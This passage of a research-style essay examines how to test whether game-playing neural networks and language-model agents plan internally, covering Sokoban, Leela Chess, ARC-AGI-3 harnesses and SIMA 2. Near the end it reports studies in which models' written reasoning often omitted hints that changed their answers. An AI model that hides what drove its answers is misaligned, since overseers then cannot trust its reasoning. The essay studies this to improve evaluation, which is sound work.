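In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez and colleagues propose a simpler test that doesn't require looking inside the network. They argue that a good planning algorithm should benefit from extra time, especially when mistakes are irreversible. When they gave their Sokoban agent extra time to compute at the start of each level, it solved considerably more levels.

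Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this in 2024 by showing the agent the starting position several times before letting it move. Six of these thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%, but more than 16 made the result slightly worse. The extra time seems to prevent hasty pushes. In levels the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early without them.

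The agent also sometimes gives itself extra time early in a level by walking in a small loop without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Forcing it to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of these early loops. The plans that probes read from its memory also improved about 60% faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about this work, calls the benefit of extra time "highly suggestive of planning".

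Bush and colleagues measured how many thinking steps the agent needs in levels with a corridor it can block, using 80 levels for each of several corridor lengths. To solve at least half the levels of a given length, the agent needed no thinking steps when the corridor was 2 squares long, two when it was 10 and three when it was 14. During these steps, its planned path grew backward from the far end of the corridor. Once the path reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent no longer blocked the way.

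We would expect this from search, but a heuristic could also explain it. Most of the network's connections pass information only between neighbouring squares, so a signal about a box at the end of a corridor takes longer to arrive when the corridor is longer. An agent using the heuristic "don't block a corridor with an unfinished box in it" would therefore need the same extra time, even if it never compared two plans.

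Extra time could also help a network improve a single plan by applying heuristics repeatedly, a possibility the 2024 study explicitly leaves open. Some of the gain may also come from filling the network's memory, which is empty at the start of a level.

One way to check for search is to see which puzzles take the agent longer. Taufeeque and colleagues found that levels with longer solutions needed more thinking steps, but the number of steps was unrelated to how many positions the route-finding algorithm A* had to expand. This suggests that the network doesn't work through positions one by one as A* does. The finding is weaker evidence against the parallel search that Bush and colleagues describe, because a network that extends many paths at once needs time mainly for the longest one.

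A better control would keep the corridor's length fixed and add tempting dead ends. Information about the box would still travel the same distance, so the heuristic should need no more time than before, but a network that follows a wrong path and has to abandon it should need more. None of these studies reports such a comparison.

Extra time can also fail to help for reasons that have little to do with whether an agent searches. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to boards larger than the 10-by-10 ones it had trained on and tested it on simple zigzag levels. It solved them up to 15 by 15, but failed at 16 by 16 however much extra time it had. The 2025 study traced failures on large boards to planned paths that fade as they get longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. An experimenter who saw only the agent's behaviour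 might have concluded that it could not plan at that distance, when its planning mechanism needed only a stronger signal.

### Look-ahead in chess networks

Sokoban suits this inspection because the layout of the network's memory matches the board. Chess networks are suitable for a similar reason. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which suggests moves. The network is a transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words. They ran it without Leela's usual tree search, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

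Jenner and colleagues concentrated on chess puzzles with a single best line of play, where simple heuristics are likely to fail. A small probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. They also replaced the network's activity on individual squares and found that the squares where future moves would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Some parts of the network carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves, as one would expect if a future move influenced the present one.

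These results fit the first and third checks, although an agent can look ahead along one good line without comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some of the missing evidence. It reports that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How far it looks depends strongly on the position, so a few well-chosen puzzles may not show what it usually does.

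Even a network that looks ahead may not act on the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there or something else overrides it. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override it. A wrong answer from an agent is therefore weak evidence that it didn't search, and finding search inside an agent doesn't prove that search produced its successes. The experimenter has to repeat the third check on the goals that the agent passed.

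### Agents with many goals

Each of these agents has one fixed goal. Leela's network is trained to win at chess, and the Sokoban agents are trained to put boxes on targets. In Sokoban, the targets can be anywhere, and Bush and colleagues found that their agent could still form plans on boards with five or six boxes and targets instead of four. Its search therefore works for new target positions. But nobody can give the agent a different goal, such as lining the boxes up against a wall or leaving one target empty. Its network starts paths from boxes and targets because training built those responses into its weights, and it has no input for specifying other starting points.

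A literature search found no study that applies all three checks to an agent trained on many goals. The analysis of the XLand agent's network didn't test for information about the future. Tong and colleagues probed their route-finding network for the distance to the destination, not for candidate routes. Richens and colleagues extract a world model from an agent's choices, and explicitly don't try to recover whatever model the agent itself uses to make them.

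This gap is not surprising, because most successful explanations of how networks work come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, as *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes. Bush and colleagues report early signs of planning in an agent playing a version of Pac-Man and in a different kind of network playing Sokoban. They say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

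The checks could still be adapted to the player on the ledge. An experimenter would train probes to read the cube's future path while the player pursues familiar goals, such as the red and blue floors, then use the same probes unchanged when the goal is purple. The baseline probes would need both the raw view and the goal description, because together they might be enough to predict an easy route. Testing the probes on an agent known not to search would also be useful, since its future moves may be just as readable.

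An experimenter could test whether the plan depends on the goal by holding the player still and changing the instruction from purple to green. If the agent uses general search, its planned path should shift to the green floor before the player moves. If the ramp is also missing, a path over the edge should appear, perhaps after a path that ends where the ramp used to be.

The last check would be to disable the parts of the network that build these paths. If the player then fails on purple but can still walk, push and recognize colours, its success probably depended on those parts. If it still delivers the cube, it must have another way of succeeding, even if the probes had shown a good plan.

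## Language-model agents whose training goals are unknown

A language model becomes an agent when software shows it what is happening and carries out the actions it writes. People can give such an agent almost any goal in ordinary English, which should help in testing it on goals far from its training. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and then on tasks of their own, but they rarely publish either. Without a list of training goals, an experimenter can argue that a test goal is far from training but can't confirm it.

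Even a small chance that an agent was trained on goals like the test goal makes a pass considerably weaker evidence of search. Suppose the probability of search is 0.3 before the test and that agents with search pass 90% of the time. Agents without search pass 10% of the time if the goal is far from their training goals, but 80% if the developer trained them on very similar ones. If the experimenter can rule out such training, a pass raises the probability of search to 0.79. With a 10% chance of such training, a pass raises it to 0.69, and with a 50% chance, to only 0.46.

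### Substitutes for a list of training goals

When an agent's training goals are unknown, test designers most often keep their tasks secret. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a series of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI, claims that the games in its latest test "can't be memorized" because some of them are hidden. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the exact tasks, as long as nobody leaks them, but developers can still train on similar ones.

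ARC Prize thinks models have been trained on puzzles similar to those in its first two tests, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent more puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of repetitions, the invented puzzles cover the space of possible puzzles so densely that a secret one is probably close to at least one of them. As evidence, the Foundation cites a trial of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the colours only as numbers and did not name the test, yet the model's reasoning correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, OpenAI said that it trained an early version of its o3 model on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset.

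Another approach is to search for near-duplicates of the test goal. A developer can search the actual training data, but an outsider can search only the web and public text collections. Finding a match is much more useful than finding none, because most searches look for similar wording. A search for "get the cube to the purple floor" could miss "shove the crate off the cliff so it lands on the violet tile". An outsider also can't search practice tasks that a developer generated privately.

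Hiding a test's name has a similar weakness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) withheld the names of the test and its games from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, two OpenAI models released after the games became public. It still could not rule out that the models recognized a game from how it looked or how it responded to their moves.

Experimenters can also change the rules of a familiar task, for example by swapping the moves of the knight and bishop in chess. The ordinary game serves as a control, and memorized openings are no longer much use. But some heuristics still work, such as not leaving a piece where the opponent can take it, and people have written about many chess variants, so the training data may cover similar games. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the agent may have worked out a good move under the new rules and then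 played the familiar one out of habit.

Finally, designers can invent a new environment, which no model can have trained on until they publish it. But a new game may still consist of familiar parts. For example, an agent might get through a maze with an unusual kind of key by recombining what it knows about mazes and keys.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 combines newly invented games with private test sets. The ARC Prize Foundation set up a small studio to design the games, and released the test in March 2026. There are 25 public games for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The Foundation calls the second set semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers.

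Each game is a series of levels on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the board changes until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody explains the rules. The games rely on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. An easy first level introduces the game, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

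To keep the games distinct, the designers compared programs that solve them. If one program can solve two games and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games are probably too similar. If each game needs a 1,000-line solution, a joint solution of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest too much overlap. This is a sensible measure of distance between two games in the set, and it captures more than differences in colour and shape. But the Foundation can't apply it to games in a developer's private training data.

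The score depends on how many actions the agent uses. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent took to complete it. The agent's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

and a level it doesn't complete scores zero. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25%, and if it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, with level 2 worth twice as much as level 1, level 3 worth three times as much, and so on. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%, however efficiently it plays. The overall score is the average over all games.

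Ten members of the public tried each game, and the baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. The Foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers for each game completed every level. The typical person does worse than this suggests. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

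The score depends on the number of actions, so an agent that shuffled objects until something worked, as the XLand agent did with its cubes, would score very low. The Foundation also stops the agent after five times the human number of actions, when a completed level would score only 4%. A high score is therefore unlikely to come from blind trial and error, but it could still come from recognition, because an agent that already knows this kind of game also needs few actions.

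Unlike the other tests described so far, ARC-AGI-3 doesn't give the agent a description of its goal. The agent learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and should win, so it has to discover what winning involves. A low score is hard to interpret because even an excellent planner would fail if it never worked out the goal.

Misreading the grid may also explain much of the early failure. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games about discovering rules, reports results on five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games in text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, whereas the preview version of the same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The comparison is rough because the text games are not exact copies and the public games are easier than the private ones. Still, it would have been a mistake to conclude from the 0.40% score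 that the model couldn't plan.

### From 0.50% to 99.9%

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, the best score on the semi-private games was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning and condensed the conversation when it grew long.

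ARC Prize ran Astra at six settings for how much it should reason:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79.26% on the Standard harness and 97.72% on the Provider Adapter, both at high effort. In December, Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reported 81.2% for Fable 5.2 on the Standard harness, the best result so far. It also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the Standard harness and 100% on the Provider Adapter, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%.

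### What the harness contributes

Astra's network was the same on both harnesses, so the gap must come from what it could remember. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the official harness of the time, the model lost its private reasoning after every action and had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the model also began to lose the record of its oldest moves. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support it.

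The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, accepts general settings available to every customer but not harnesses built for the test. That seems right for a test of search, too. Preserving an agent's own conclusions doesn't seem to count as outside help, because remembering them is part of working something out and preserving them doesn't give the agent somebody else's plan.

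But the gap doesn't show what kind of memory matters. An agent that loses its reasoning may lose a half-finished plan, but it may also forget what the blue button does, which would lower its score whether or not it searches. An experimenter could separate these effects by deleting the agent's plans while letting it keep a list of the rules it has discovered. If its score hardly falls, the agent can rebuild a plan from the rules whenever it needs one. If its score falls sharply, the agent probably depends on working through a plan over many moves.

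Other harnesses contribute much more than memory. The Foundation asked researchers to build some while looking at only three of the public games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but in another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The Foundation concludes that the gains from such engineering don't carry over to unseen games. A harness from NVIDIA raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). In 22 of the 25 games, its agents saved a model of the game as runnable code.

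With a model of the game in code, an agent can try out moves without using up actions in the game. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets it write and run programs. Astra wrote search algorithms and planners for the games. For a maze-like game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened in the game.

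In cases like this, we can read the code to see that the whole system searches, so we don't need probes for that. The system resembles DeepLTL, where a planner outside the network chose the sequence of subgoals, except that here the network wrote the planner itself. Writing a suitable planner for an unfamiliar game is impressive, but a model could do it without any search inside its network, by adapting from memory one of the thousands of route-finding programs that programmers have published.

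### Could developers have trained on similar games?

Anyone can train on the public games, so success on them isn't evidence of search unless we know how the agent achieved it. To illustrate the problem, the Foundation released a lookup-table program that scores 100% on all 25 games by replaying recordings of human players.

Training cutoff dates help a little in judging whether a model was trained on the games. *Schema* (2026) reports that models whose training data ended before the public release reached at most 30% on the official harness. Later models' training data could include the games, recordings of people playing them, and discussions of how to win. But these models are also better at most other things, so their higher scores don't show that they learned from this material.

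The semi-private games are better evidence. The Foundation made them harder than the public ones and deliberately gave them mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, so training on the 25 public games would be of limited use. Training on thousands of newly generated games might help much more, which the Foundation calls "domain-specific overfitting". It tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but promises this only "to the extent possible", because it reaches commercial models through their developers' servers and can't inspect how the developers trained them.

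Suitable practice games are easy to find. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes PuzzleJAX, which offers more than 2,500 puzzle games, converted from a simple language called PuzzleScript into a form that runs on the chips used to train AI. A company could also have a language model write new games, then train an agent to discover their rules. After enough practice, an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game might be a familiar kind of task even if its rules were far from those seen in training, as happened with the networks that practised on thousands of small invented languages.

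With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may have planned exceptionally well, or it may have already had a good idea of how such games work and needed less exploration. To help distinguish these explanations, a tester could look at the first few moves in each game. An agent that presses unfamiliar buttons once, notes what they do and then heads straight for the goal has probably learned the rules on the spot. If it plays correctly before it could have learned the rules, it must have guessed or recognized them.

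It would be hard to argue that the chance Astra was trained on lookalike puzzles is much below 50%, because such training is useful and cheap. The semi-private scores show that Astra isn't replaying stored solutions, but its network might still succeed by relying on general-purpose heuristics for exploring and solving puzzles.

### Games withheld from SIMA 2

SIMA 2, an agent that DeepMind built on its Gemini language model, follows instructions in 3D video games, so it receives its goal as an input instead of discovering it. DeepMind trained it on some games and withheld others. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports that the agent beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, in two withheld environments, the survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft called MineDojo. DeepMind also tried it less formally in a game called The Gunk and in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates playable environments.

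SIMA 2 had not acted in these environments during training, but it may have been trained on text about them. Minecraft is one of the most written-about games in the world, and a language model's web training data almost certainly includes instructions for making a pickaxe. The agent may therefore have needed only to carry out a plan it had learned from text. This is less likely in a world that Genie 3 has just generated, although a familiar instruction such as "go to the red house" still doesn't require much planning.

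We also can't tell how the new agent succeeds by comparing it with SIMA 1, because better vision or a better grasp of English would raise its score too. It would be more informative to test the agent in a generated world with a missing ramp and in a matched control with the ramp in place.

### Plans in written reasoning

A language model produces text in tokens, each about as long as a short word. It makes one pass through its network for each token, then adds that token to its input for the next pass. A reasoning model writes out its thinking this way before it answers. On the ledge, it might propose carrying the cube down the ramp, then write that there is no ramp. It might then propose pushing the cube over the edge, predict that the cube would land on purple, and choose to push.

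If the written text counts as part of the agent, this is internal search, and probably fairly general, since it works for whatever goal the prompt contains.

Whether the network searches within a single pass is a separate question. It could produce each sentence about the ledge using a learned heuristic, such as one for listing common ways to move an object or one for recalling that unsupported objects fall. The comparison takes place in the written text, much as someone can do long division on paper using only memorized facts about small numbers.

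An experimenter can test what the agent does in a single pass by requiring it to choose its action without writing anything first. The chess and shortest-path networks discussed earlier had to work without written deliberation, and both explanations could still account for their successes. If a language model solves an interference goal only when it can write, it probably used the writing for computation it could not do in a single pass. If it succeeds either way, finding out how would require a probe. A useful control is to have the agent write the same amount of irrelevant text, since extra tokens give the network more computation even when their content is useless.

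Astra's results at the "none" setting are not such a test, because it could probably still plan in its replies. It scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort at this minimum. Under the official ARC-AGI-3 prompt, only the last action in a reply is executed and the whole reply carries forward to the next turn, so a model can write as much as it likes before choosing. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%). It may have moved its planning from private reasoning, which the harness discards, to notes, which the harness keeps, but ARC Prize doesn't test this.

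### Does the written plan decide the action?

A model could choose its move first and then write a plausible plan to go with it. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compared 160 replays with the models' written reasoning, which is a good way to find where a model misunderstood a game. But this comparison can't establish whether the reasoning produced the moves, because we could see a sensible explanation followed by the matching move in either case.

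Experiments on simpler tasks suggest that the connection between a model's written reasoning and its answers varies. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 only 39%. These models are old, and answering a question in one go is quite different from playing a game over hundreds of moves.

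In the memory experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra both played much better when they kept their written reasoning, so something in it must affect their later moves in the games too. The experiments don't show whether the models follow the plans in that reasoning or only use its facts about the game.

Astra's notes would allow a more direct check. On the Standard harness, it wrote down the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the steps it intended to take, in a compact notation of its own. An experimenter could change one future step in a plan, leave the rules alone and see what Astra does, much as Bush and colleagues altered the plans of their Sokoban agent. An agent that uses its plans should follow the new step if it still leads to the goal, and an agent that searches should notice if the step would ruin the level and replace it before making the move.

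Outsiders can do this only where they can read and edit what the model carries forward. The Provider Adapter preserves Astra's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize can't see, so only OpenAI could run the complete test on the harness where Astra scored 99.9%.
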